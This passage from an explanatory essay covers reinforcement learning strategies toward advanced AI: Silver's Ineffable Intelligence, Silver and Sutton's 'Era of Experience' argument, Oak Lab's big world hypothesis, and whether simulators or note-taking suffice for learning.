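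David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company is committed to using reinforcement learning to build it. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest first funding round, at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of its later hires had worked on AlphaStar. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, the company wants an AI that learns from its own experience and had no product in June.

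In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that human data would soon limit progress and that agents should learn mainly by interacting with the world. They suggested basing rewards on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of people's opinions of an answer. They also acknowledged that agents trained by reinforcement learning had mastered simulated problems with exact rewards but not open-ended ones.

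Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They conclude that an agent's approximations of the world need continual updating, according to the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want to build agents that never stop learning. Patel, by contrast, describes today's reinforcement learning as a way of generating synthetic data, since developers use a grader to pick good answers and then train the model on them.

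The hypothesis is a plausible description of the world, but it does not make every simulator inadequate. Swift trained in a simulator that left out nearly everything except a drone, its sensors and some gates, and that was enough for it to beat champions. A proof checker does not need to represent the physical world at all. The hypothesis applies more to bookkeeping, where suppliers, tax rules and software change after training ends.

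A model with fixed weights can still adapt by taking notes, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Notes may not be enough for months of work, since they hardly helped the somewhat older models that Epoch AI tested on *Earthborne Rangers*.
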